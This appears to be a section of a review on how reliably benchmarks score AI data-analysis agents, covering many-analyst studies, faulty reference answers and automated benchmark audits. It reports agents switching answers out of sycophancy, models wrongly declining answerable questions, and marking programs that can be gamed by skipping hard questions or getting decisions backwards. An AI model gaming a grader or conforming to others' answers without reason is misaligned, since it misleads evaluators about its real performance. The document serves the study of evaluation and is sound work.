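| Feature | Median change | IQR | Main choice | IQR within each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Measure used | 1.35 to 2.59* |
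| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Measure, and whether to ignore its sign | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 0.003 to 0.11 |

*Leaves out six agents that used a rarer measure.

Trading volume can mean the number of shares traded or their total value in dollars. If people trade 100 shares at $10 one year and 95 shares at $11.20 the next, share volume falls by 5%, but dollar volume rises from $1,000 to $1,064, or 6.4%. Likewise, agents that measured SPY's volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6%.

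The IQR is large because 60 of the 150 agents used share volume, which puts the lowest quarter of the estimates near −4.6 and the highest quarter near 6.1, a gap of 10.7 points. Within each of the two groups, the middle half of the estimates spans at most a quarter of a point.

The IQR is an imperfect measure of disagreement because it can be small even when a question has a second defensible answer. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 chose share volume and the IQR fell to 1.7. The question was just as ambiguous, but one different choice among 35 has almost no effect on the middle half of the results.

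All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, including those with opposite signs. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about one quantity, so it doesn't show that another analyst may have measured a different one. A benchmark that stored 6.1% as its reference answer would reject every agent that correctly calculated the change in share volume. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but even a more skilled model could not determine whether a question about "volume" means shares or dollars.

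The results for the other features are less clear-cut. For market efficiency, grouping the agents by their main choice hardly reduced the IQR. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. Those that kept its sign found a typical decline of 0.6% a year, while those that ignored the sign found a rise of 1.6%. Gao and Xiao consider both choices defensible, but their evidence is weaker here than for volume because much of the variation remains among agents that made the same main choice.

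The pilot's results do not give a rate of disagreement for survey questions, because market researchers have several established measures of efficiency or price impact, while a federal survey often comes with an official definition. The volume result is still relevant because a yearly change in volume is a descriptive figure that requires no theory of cause and effect, and "volume" is ambiguous without a unit, much as "uninsured" is ambiguous without a time period.

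### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would help agents settle on better answers. Two AI reviewers rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agents submitted revised versions. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the IQR for each feature changed by less than 11%. Across all six features, 28% of the estimates moved towards the overall median and 36% moved away from it.

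In the final stage, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports, which had a much larger effect. Within the types of measure that converged, the IQR fell by 80% to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top reports.

Of the agents that had used dollar volume, 87% switched to share volume, and 68% of those that had used share volume switched to dollar volume. If the 90 agents that had not used share volume all began with dollar volume, the number using dollar volume fell from 90 to about 53, and the number using share volume rose from 60 to about 97. Anyone following the majority would have concluded at first that volume was rising by about 6% a year, and later that it was falling by almost 5%. The data had not changed, and Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches.

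As with a majority vote among reproduction teams, agreement is good evidence only if the analysts' mistakes are independent. When they copy one another, a mistake in the original spreads to everyone. Statisticians can express this with an effective number of analysts:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and 150 analysts count as 150. If ρ is 0.5, the 150 analysts provide about as much information as two independent analysts. If they all copy one report, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

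High ratings for the original reports do not solve this problem, because an AI reviewer can rate a well-written analysis of share volume highly without any reason to think that the question was about shares. Gao and Xiao suggest that the agents converged out of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are shown. The instructions may also have contributed, because they presented the five reports as the highest-rated and then asked for a revised version.

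### Habits of model families

Agents can also agree without seeing each other's work, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In the market pilot, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured efficiency by autocorrelation, while all of those running on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. Opus agents also used logarithms much more often than Sonnet agents. Running more copies of Opus would have made the variance ratio look like a consensus.

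Even a mixed group can overlook a common method. All 150 agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of the teams in the human study that the pilot imitated calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their request for an "average per-year change" may have steered agents towards a trend line.

Alizadeh and colleagues found similar patterns in the immigration task. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, while Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. The next table compares the resulting estimates with those of 20 teams drawn at random from the original study, weighting each team or run equally.

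| | Significant and negative | Not significant | Significant and positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Codex came close to the human pattern. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports more generally that AI agents capture much of the variation among human researchers. Claude Code was further from the human pattern. It produced about three times as many estimates per run as Codex, but very few were significant and positive. Running more analyses therefore doesn't guarantee a wider range of results. Someone using only Claude Code would have seen much less of the evidence against the hypothesis.

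Model families also differ in which methods they grade as valid. After the pilot, Gao and Xiao used agents to list and grade the analytic choices in ten published studies, then repeated this with a model from another developer. The two sets of grades agreed on 221 of the 334 options that could be matched, or 66%. Agreement was higher for estimation methods (74%) than for what to measure and in whom (60%). A benchmark writer who asks one model to list all defensible answers will therefore get a list that partly depends on which model they chose.

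### Choices that reports leave out

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built their list of analysts' choices from the code, whereas researchers usually check each analysis against an existing list. They used 204 of the football analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Bertran and colleagues had collected, along with scripts from 19 of the human teams. A language model extracted each decision from the code and then grouped decisions about the same question.

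They found 317 points at which the analyses could differ. Most arose in only a few analyses, so Balaji and colleagues looked for those that were both common and divisive. To measure how divided the analysts were, they used an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / Σ *sₖ*²

where *sₖ* is the share of analyses that chose option *k*. If analysts split evenly between two options, the result is 2. If 90% choose one and 10% the other, it is only 1.22. Seventeen decision points had a value above 1.5 and arose in at least a quarter of the analyses. They included the method for calculating standard errors and the treatment of players without a skin-tone rating.

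Sixty percent of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues used. Some of the missing ones concern possible errors more than judgment calls. For example, some scripts turned off all software warnings, which could hide a model that had failed to fit properly. An evaluator who checks only the choice of controls and regression method would miss this.

Balaji and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so reading the reports alone would miss them. This rate is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when they used a different model to match the code to the text. The total of 317 is also uncertain, because repeated runs of the grouping step on identical input gave totals between about 281 and 317. However, two complete runs of the process agreed on all the decision points that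 arose in more than ten analyses.

Even the longer list, with 36 decision points, explained only part of the disagreement. When Balaji and colleagues used it to predict results they had held back, it accounted for 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in the size of the estimates on a logarithmic scale. Combinations of choices may explain some of the rest, as in the immigration study. The exercise also cannot show which choices caused a different result, because an agent that makes one unusual choice may make others.

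Published research has similar gaps. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers. For each paper, an agent identified the four to six analysis choices that most threatened the main claim. The papers did not discuss 42% of these choices. For 16% of the claims that reported an effect in a particular direction, changing one choice reduced the share of specifications in which the claim held from at least half to at most a tenth. The choice that mattered most was most often the definition of the outcome.

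### Mistakes or missing rules?

Agents' errors are easier to see in a reproduction task, because it has a known result. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to recompute 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's immigration study, which 85 human teams had tried to reproduce. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex matched 77.8%. When they also had the exact model specification, both agents matched the sign and significance of over 91%, but Claude Code matched only 17.2% of the odds ratios to three decimals and Codex matched 58.1%.

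With the original code, both agents reproduced every odds ratio. The human teams had done less well with the code, even though they had to match the figures only to within 1%, but they worked under different conditions. This shows that the agents could run or translate a complete analysis accurately, but they might still make mistakes when writing one from scratch, which is harder.

Alizadeh and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to four decisions that neither the article nor its supplement mentions. These included how to combine education categories and how to treat the self-employment of people outside the labour force. These choices differed between runs, and the number of people in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000. Most of these mismatches seem to come from missing rules rather than a lack of skill.

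One of the four is harder to excuse, because treating a code for missing answers as a real income would be an error whether or not the article warned against it. The income variable in the 1996 survey uses 999,996 for people who gave no answer.

The agents also exposed an error in the published results. The article marks one coefficient with two asterisks for significance, but its *z*-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the article's key. Even an agent that ran the original code correctly would fail to match that entry.

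## Benchmarks that accept several answers or audit their own

Benchmark makers have tried several ways to avoid rejecting good answers when the reference is faulty or the question is unclear. Some accept more than one answer or search their own tasks for faults. Others leave out questions that have no unique answer, or let the agent ask what a question means. Very little of this work uses survey data. The methods could carry over to a survey benchmark, but the error rates might be quite different.

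### Marking choices instead of numbers

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that grades an agent's analytic choices and ignores its final estimate. It has 12 datasets with one research question each, including the red-card question. Only two datasets, questionnaire answers about extramarital affairs and students' ratings of their teachers, come close to survey data. The rest cover subjects such as mortgage lending, hurricanes and nut-cracking by chimpanzees. None of the 12 is a weighted sample of a national population.

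Gu and colleagues recruited 11 analysts with four to eight years of experience to make the list of accepted decisions. Several analysts worked on each question independently and recorded every decision. GPT-4 then suggested more, and the analysts judged whether its suggestions and one another's decisions were justified. Agreement was 75% to 80% on fellow analysts' decisions but 13% to 27% on GPT-4's, and many of the disputed suggestions were left off the list. After a group discussion to settle differences, the list had 536 decisions: 118 about which concepts to include, 246 about preparing the data and 172 about the statistical model.

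An agent submits its own decisions of these three kinds, and a program looks for each one on the list:

- **Concepts.** A language model checks whether two descriptions mean the same thing and play the same role. "Player physicality" matches "how physically imposing the player is" if both are control variables.
- **Data preparation.** If a column in the agent's table has the same values as an analyst's column, the agent gets credit for every step that led to it, whatever code it used. It can also get credit for applying the same kind of step to the same columns with a different setting, such as a cut-off of 0.45 instead of 0.5.
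- **Statistical model.** A language model compares the type of model and the concepts in it.

Two of the researchers checked 615 outputs from the language-model parts of this process and found 92% to 97% of them correct, depending on the part. However, the rule about settings allows any difference between cut-offs, so a filter with an absurd cut-off would match as well as one with a slightly different cut-off.

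Gu and colleagues use two measures. Let *R* be the set of decisions in one run and *G* the set of accepted decisions for that question. Then

precision = |*R* ∩ *G*| / |*R*|

coverage = |(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*₁₀) ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

Precision is the share of the agent's decisions that are on the list. If four of its five decisions are on the list, precision is 80%. Coverage is the share of the list that the agent reaches across ten runs. If the list has ten decisions and the runs together reach six of them, coverage is 60%. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 69%, so an agent can't do well by repeating one safe analysis or by listing every decision it can.

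The language models of 2024 did poorly. The highest overall score was 44.8%, from a GPT-4o agent that could run code. Among language models that had to answer in one turn, precision was below 35% for statistical models and coverage was below 13%. Most repeated the same basic analysis, but agents that could look at the data produced more varied analyses.

Some of these low scores may be unfair, because a valid choice that is missing from the list earns nothing. If the fifth decision in the example above is sound, the agent's precision should be 100%, but it gets 80%. The requirement for consensus makes this more likely, since a good choice that only one analyst would defend can drop out. Balaji and colleagues found with the football analyses that lists of this kind can also be far from complete.

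Gu and colleagues read 56 of the outputs and found real faults, such as redundant variables. But they also count it as a weakness when a model includes no control variables. Leaving them out is the right analysis if the red-card question is read as being about the raw difference between players. To find out how much of the low precision came from sound but unlisted choices, someone would have to judge the unmatched decisions one by one.

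BLADE's approach would be useful for survey analysis because it could show that an agent had used the interview weight where the examination weight was required, even if the percentage fell within the tolerance. But it would need a second check on the number itself, because an agent can make the right analytic choices and still miscalculate the result.

### Sorting the failures of a data-pipeline benchmark

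A benchmark can also keep its single reference answers and investigate answers that don't match them. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) did this for ELT-Bench, which tests whether agents can build pipelines that copy raw data from several sources into one database and turn it into tables for analysis. None of the databases the paper describes holds survey responses, but many of the columns are descriptive figures, such as the number of matches a football team won in a season. The results are therefore more relevant to descriptive queries than those of BLADE.

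The benchmark has 100 tasks with 203 tables, and a table passes only if every column matches. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 46 tables, or 22.66%. Zanoli and colleagues examined the 660 columns that failed in 81 tasks. For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to write a query that reproduced the reference values, and ran it to check. It succeeded for 630. A data engineer then read every report and assigned each mismatch to one cause.

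| Cause | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 442 | 67.0% |
| Equivalent answer that the marking program rejected | 156 | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Wrong reference values | 30 | 4.5% |

A third of the failed columns were therefore the benchmark's fault, and 67 of the 81 tasks had at least one.

Most of these faults were in formatting. For the column "The GNP growth rate of the country", the agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, and the reference was 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, and the program rejected every one.

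One description asked for matches won "in the 2010 season", which is ambiguous because football seasons run across two calendar years. The agent chose 2009/10 and the reference used 2010/11, and their answers agreed for only about 40% of teams. The agent's reading was as defensible as measuring trading volume in dollars.

The wrong reference values were harder to explain. One column had to mark posts by "the most influential user" of an online forum. In the reference, the marked posts came from two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, although about 300 users had higher scores, including one with 87,393. Zanoli and colleagues tried five sensible definitions of influence, including the most posts and the highest reputation, and none reproduced the reference.

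To test the sorting, three other people classified a random sample of 50 columns. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. However, they worked from the same model-written reports, so their agreement shows that people interpret the reports consistently, not that the reports are right. A query that reproduces the reference is good evidence of how someone calculated it, but deciding whether the description required that calculation still takes judgement, and some of the 442 "agent errors" may be defensible choices.

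Zanoli and colleagues considered replacing the 30 wrong references and asked three engineers to write their own queries from the descriptions and the data, without seeing the reference or the model's proposal. This was in effect a small many-analyst study of descriptive queries. On average, two engineers got the same result for 57.8% of columns, and for six columns all three results differed. These columns were chosen because they had already caused trouble, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary queries. The disagreement does show that a question with a wrong reference can lack a unique answer. Zanoli and colleagues deleted all 30 columns, which make up 1.2% of the benchmark.

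They also changed the marking program to accept equivalent formats. With both changes, the same agent passed 66 tables (32.51%) instead of 46, and a second agent passed 66 instead of 41. Most of the first agent's gain came from the new marking program, which alone raised its total to 61.

The new program doesn't seem too lenient. Three engineers checked 20 columns that it had newly accepted and judged them all equivalent to the reference. It may still be too strict. Of 15 columns that it still rejected, the engineers considered at least seven equivalent (the paper's figures imply seven in one place and all 15 in another). The audit also concentrated on failures, so it was much better at finding good answers that failed than bad answers that passed. The only check on passes was a sample of 15 columns, all of which the engineers accepted.

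Zanoli and colleagues deliberately left the 32 ambiguous columns unchanged because they think agents should handle uncertain instructions. That is a reasonable thing to test, but this benchmark doesn't test it, because it scores only the finished table. An agent that notices the two meanings of "2010 season" but picks the wrong one gets the same score as an agent that never noticed them, and an agent that guesses correctly gets full credit.

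### Automated audits

Reading 660 reports by hand takes a long time, and several groups have tried to automate more of the work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, in which a language model reads a task's instructions, reference program, marking program and software setup together and looks for contradictions. People then decide which of its findings are real.

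Tu and colleagues first applied BenchGuard to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times. The team that built the benchmark confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the marking program looked for the drugs' names. In another, the reference program read a different data file from the one named in the instructions. These 12 cases show that BenchGuard finds real defects, but they can't be used to estimate how many it misses, because BenchGuard itself found them.

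BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a better test. Experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. Five models together found 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. Twenty-one of the 24 issues were gaps or ambiguities in the instructions. For example, one question was about which genes differ between patients and a control group, but it didn't mention that the reference program also adjusted for sex. LongDA's obesity block has the same kind of gap, because its exclusion of pregnant women is unstated.

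The models also raised many points that the experts had not. Of 383 findings, 272 matched none of the 24 issues, even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about marking, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the setup already supplies | 44 |
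| Useful clarification that would not affect marks | 44 |
| Strong sign of a contradiction | 24 |

The last group covered only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples, which all five models noticed and the experts had missed. Most of the other findings were false alarms or trivial. The 48 objections to defensible choices are the most awkward, since following them would only replace one good answer with another. But the sorting took less than an hour, and the audit itself cost $14.38. For comparison, Zanoli and colleagues paid $343 to run one agent through ELT-Bench once.

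*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, which used an agent that could open files and run commands. The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The nine subject areas did not include survey analysis, so none of these rates is a good estimate for a benchmark like LongDA.

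Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of the major findings by hand. They fully upheld 73% and at least partly upheld 91%, so 9% to 27% were false alarms, depending on how the partial cases are counted. If 73% held for every flagged task, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault. This estimate is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks and the audit also misses faults. The audit had found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, independently fixed.

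Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by almost 10% on Terminal-Bench 2 and on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rise alone doesn't prove that those tasks were faulty, because removing tasks that were only difficult would also raise scores.

An auditor can find contradictions only between documents it has. An auditor of a survey benchmark built from official reports would need the report as well as the question and the codebook. Without the report by Emmerich and colleagues, a model could flag that the obesity question may need to mention pregnancy, but it couldn't determine which rule the agency had followed.

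### One missing rule and 27 wrong answers

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to individual cases, such as tax returns and workplace tasks. None of the nine uses survey data. The clearest finding concerns RuleArena Tax, where models calculate how much tax a person owes. At one step on the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts one line from another, with the instruction "If zero or less, enter -0-". The program that produced the reference answers left out this rule.

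In one case the subtraction is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. A model that follows the form enters 0 and finds that the person owes $703. The reference program instead carried the −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then regraded three models' existing answers.

| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
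| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

One answer that had passed now failed. Its errors had cancelled out in such a way that it matched the wrong reference.

These faults were entirely in the reference answers, since the question stated the rule and left the models no discretion. A fault in a marking program can distort scores even more. The program for a set of tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it treated $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both problems raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

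In a benchmark of questions about policy documents, Xiao and Cai investigated a suggestion to reverse one of the reference answers and rejected it as a false alarm. They also separate repairs by whether the models have to answer again. After correcting a reference answer or a marking program, someone can mark the old answers again, but changing a question changes the task, so the models have to give new answers. In a survey benchmark, replacing CDC's mistaken 10.8% with 11.6% would only require marking the old answers again, while adding "age-adjusted" to a question would require new ones.

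### Leaving out questions without a unique answer

Another option is to remove the doubtful questions before testing any model. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, using computer-generated records from fictional companies, including sales, support tickets and phone calls. Because they generate all the records, a program can compute every answer exactly. The researchers work for Eon, the company that produced the benchmark.

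Gruenbaum and colleagues state all definitions in their harder questions and explain how to break ties. If a company's records still leave two possible answers, for example because two customers tie for the largest total of open sales, they drop the question for that company. Zanoli and colleagues, by contrast, usually counted it as an agent error when an agent picked one of several tied items at random.

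Gruenbaum and colleagues don't report how many questions they dropped because of ties, so the loss of coverage is unknown. A program could easily apply a similar rule to a survey question like "Which state has the highest uninsured rate?" by checking for ties, but it couldn't detect that "uninsured" might refer to a whole year or to a single day. Someone has to think of both meanings and compute both figures. Dropping every ambiguous question would also remove many of the questions that people most want answered. Adding a definition keeps the question, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether an agent would have noticed the ambiguity.

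Era also includes questions that the records can't answer, such as one about a customer-satisfaction score that no system stores. The correct response is to say so. Giving agents this option has a drawback, as the results for nine models show. Each model answered 33 questions three times, for a total of 891 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 561 |
| Wrong answer | 119 |
| Declined a question that had an answer | 99 |
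| No usable answer | 112 |

Overall, the models declined answerable questions almost as often as they gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest accuracy at 76.8%, gave no wrong answers but wrongly declined ten times. GPT-5.4 Mini gave 41 wrong answers and wrongly declined 14 times. A benchmark that counts only matches would score both failures the same, although a wrong figure is usually worse for the user than being told that the agent couldn't find one.

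### Asking first, or stating a plan

An agent that finds a question unclear could also ask about it. In ShARC, one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, the reference answer is sometimes a request for clarification. The model reads a rule, a description of someone's situation and the conversation so far, then has to answer or ask for the missing fact. These references can be faulty too. In two records with identical text, one reference was "No" and the other was a question. Such conflicts are rare, and Xiao and Cai found none among the 8,276 test records.

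ShARC uses written rules, not data files, but asking clarifying questions would also work for a survey query. With the five invented respondents from the start, the agent could ask whether to count the "don't know", and the reply would determine the correct answer. The benchmark would need a prepared reply to each likely question and a penalty for needless ones, or an agent could do well by asking about everything. A fair rule would reward a question only when the defensible answers differ by more than the tolerance. Asking whether to adjust the hypertension rate for age would then earn credit, but asking whether to include pregnant women in the overall obesity rate would not.

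A written plan gives the marker similar information without a conversation. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes ReplicatorBench, in which agents repeat published studies from the social and behavioural sciences. Each agent must register a plan before it analyses anything, and is marked partly on whether it keeps to the plan and how it handles ambiguous or missing information. These studies are closer in subject to survey research than any others here, though the announcement doesn't break them down by type of data. The Center for Open Science is also developing a robustness benchmark, which will test whether agents make consistent and justified choices when several are reasonable. BLADE attempted something similar in 2024.

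For a descriptive query, a registered plan would show which estimand the agent chose. If the plan specifies age adjustment, a program can compare the agent's 44.5% for hypertension with the age-adjusted reference rather than the crude rate of 47.7%.

### Cost, coverage and gaming

| Method | Survey data | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of accepted choices, Gu and colleagues | 2 of 12 datasets, loosely | Several experts for every question | Sound choices that nobody listed |
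| Sorting of failures, Zanoli and colleagues | None described | A person reads every report | Wrong answers that passed |
| Automated audit, Tu and colleagues | None | Under $15 for 50 tasks, plus review | Rules in documents the auditor lacks |
| Exclusion, Gruenbaum and colleagues | None | Computing the possible answers | Meanings that nobody thought of |
| Clarification, as in ShARC | None | Prepared replies | Questions that nobody prepared for |

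Changes that make marking fairer can also make it easier to exploit. Suppose a benchmark accepts two uninsured rates: 8.2%, the share of people uninsured at a point in time, and 5.2%, the share uninsured for a whole year. With a tolerance of one percentage point either side of each, the accepted range grows from 2 points to 4, so a careless analysis is more likely to be marked correct. Requiring the agent to state its definition solves most of this problem, because an answer of 5.2% would be marked wrong if the agent defined the rate as the share uninsured at a point in time.

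Accepting different formats carries a similar risk. A program that treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal will also pass an agent whose answer is wrong by a factor of 100. In a survey, 0.5 could mean half the population or one person in 200. Asking the agent for the unit along with the number is safer than having the program guess it.

Some marking programs can be gamed even with a single reference answer. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai found that the program checked only the costs, so a reply that got every budget decision backwards received full marks. The official program for ConditionalQA, which tests questions about policy documents, left unanswered questions out of the average, so a system could raise its score by skipping the hard ones. When Xiao and Cai counted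 missing answers as zero, Gemma's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%. Its answers were missing because of formatting failures, not an attempt to cheat.

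## When a different answer counts as an error

Every benchmark marking method requires someone to decide which analytic choices are acceptable. Researchers who run multiverse analyses make the same decision when they choose which specifications to include. Two of their papers give criteria that also help with survey queries.

### Which choices are interchangeable?

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) advise researchers to report the results of all reasonable specifications. They call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory under test, is expected to be statistically valid, and does not duplicate another. For example, analysts often add a small number to a variable before taking its logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. Adding 1.1 instead of 1 makes almost no difference, so one version is enough.

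A descriptive query has no theory for the analysis to fit, so the analysis has to fit the estimand. If the question is about the population, an analysis that ignores the survey weights is not statistically valid. A duplicate analysis is not wrong, but ten near-copies provide little more evidence for a figure than one analysis does.

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which specifications are valid. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, add that published multiverse analyses rarely explain why the researchers treated their options as interchangeable. They describe three reasons to expect different results from two options before anyone runs them:

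- One option may measure the concept better. In a study they criticise, researchers measured teenagers' well-being with thousands of shortened questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores is signal rather than noise. A single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14.
- The options may estimate different quantities, as the crude and age-adjusted hypertension rates do.
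- One option may be less precise. An analyst who calculated the obesity rate only from people who gave fasting blood would be estimating it from a needlessly small sample.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then sort decisions into three types. The survey examples in the table apply their scheme to cases from earlier sections.

| Type of decision | Survey example | How to treat the options |
|---|---|---|
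| Equivalent: the options should give practically the same result | Including or excluding pregnant women in the overall obesity rate | Accept either |
| Not equivalent: one option is better justified | Using the examination weight or the interview weight for BMI | Reject the worse one |
| Uncertain: the options may differ, and nobody can say which is better | Counting people uninsured all year or at one point in time, if the question doesn't say | Accept either, but keep the results separate |

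Two options can both be defensible without being equivalent, and *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) lists defensibility and equivalence among the properties researchers should evaluate. The uncertain cases also differ between research and benchmarks. A researcher may be unsure how the world works, and more evidence could help, whereas an analyst given an underspecified query is unsure what the questioner wants, which no survey data can reveal.

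### A test in five questions

An auditor who has the analyst's code, the question and the documentation can judge a rejected answer by asking these questions in order:

1. **Does the code do what the analyst says?** If the report says that the analysis leaves out refusals but the code keeps them, the answer is an analyst error. Gao and Xiao told their code-reviewing agent to treat this kind of mismatch as the worst class of failure. In one case, an agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomization test.
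2. **Does the analysis obey the question and the documentation?** Ignoring a required weight or a stated age limit is also an error.
3. **Does it estimate a quantity that the question could mean?** The share of households with no insured member is not an answer to a question about the share of people without insurance, however carefully the analyst calculated it.
4. **If several quantities fit the question, did the analyst say which one they chose?** If so, the answer is defensible. If not, the calculation may still be sound, but a reader could misunderstand the figure.
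5. **Does the reference answer survive recomputation?** If new code, written from the question and the supplied files, does not reproduce the reference under any permitted reading, the benchmark is probably at fault.

When an answer format allows only a number, as in LongDA, it would be unfair to penalize an agent for not explaining its choice. The auditor should look for the choice in the code instead.

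The order in which an auditor checks the analysis and the reference answer matters when both are wrong. An analyst who ignores the survey weights has made an error even if the reference answer is also wrong, but an auditor who checked the reference first might excuse the analyst's error.

For a whole benchmark, it makes more sense to recompute all the reference answers before marking any responses. Gao and Xiao do something similar with published papers, reproducing the main estimates to within 15% before going further. Checking references can reveal many faults. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found wrong reference queries, misleading explanations or ambiguous wording in 263 of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark in which AI systems turn questions into database queries.

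### Two invented queries

Suppose a city surveys its adults, and a benchmark includes the question "What percentage of adults rode a bicycle in the past seven days? Use the survey weights and leave out people who did not know." The weighted counts are 12,000 yes, 36,000 no and 2,000 who did not know. The only correct answer is 12,000 ÷ (12,000 + 36,000) = 25%.

A second query about the same survey is "What percentage of workers work from home?" Suppose the weighted data contain 100 workers, each working five days a week. Of these, 68 never work at home, 18 do so one day a week and 14 do so every day. The documentation does not define working from home, and the city has never published a figure for it. The benchmark's writer counted people who work at home most of the week and stored 14% as the reference answer.

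| Query | Answer | With a 5% tolerance | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 31% | Rejected | Error: the analyst ignored the weights |
| Bicycles | 24% | Accepted | Error: the report says the don't-knows are out, but the code keeps them |
| Home working | 32% | Rejected | Defensible: the analyst counted anyone with at least one day at home, and said so |
| Home working | 17.6% | Rejected | Error: this is the share of working days spent at home, not the share of workers |

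The defensible answer of 32% is much further from the reference than the mistaken 17.6%, so distance from the reference is a poor guide to which answer is mistaken. If the city had published a figure that counted only people at home most of the week, and the benchmark's writer had copied it without that definition, rejecting 32% would be a reference fault.

The 24% passes because the file has few don't-knows. The faulty script excludes code 9, but this file codes don't-knows as 99, so the script leaves them in and divides 12,000 by 50,000 instead of 48,000. Jin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding records to the databases behind six questions, so that wrong queries no longer gave the right result. A survey benchmark could run the agent's code on an altered copy of the file. If the copy had 8,000 more don't-knows, the faulty script would give 20.7% and fail, while a correct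 one would still give 25%.

### What a score of 70% can mean

Suppose an AI system answers 100 invented queries, and 70 of its answers match the reference. An auditor applies the test to all 100.

| Result | Answers | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Match, with a sound method | 67 | Yes |
| Match, with a wrong method | 3 | No |
| Mismatch, analyst error | 20 | No |
| Mismatch, defensible answer | 6 | Yes |
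| Mismatch, faulty reference | 4 | Yes |

The share of sound answers is

(70 − 3 + 6 + 4) / 100 = 77%

The four answers with faulty references count as sound only because the auditor found no mistake in the system's own work.

Before any audit, a score of 70% means that the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from 70%, if all the mismatches are errors, to 100%, if none are. This assumes that every match is sound. Without that assumption, the share could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%. For GPT-5 on LongDA, the upper limit is about 91%, because the model gave no usable answer to about 9% of the queries.

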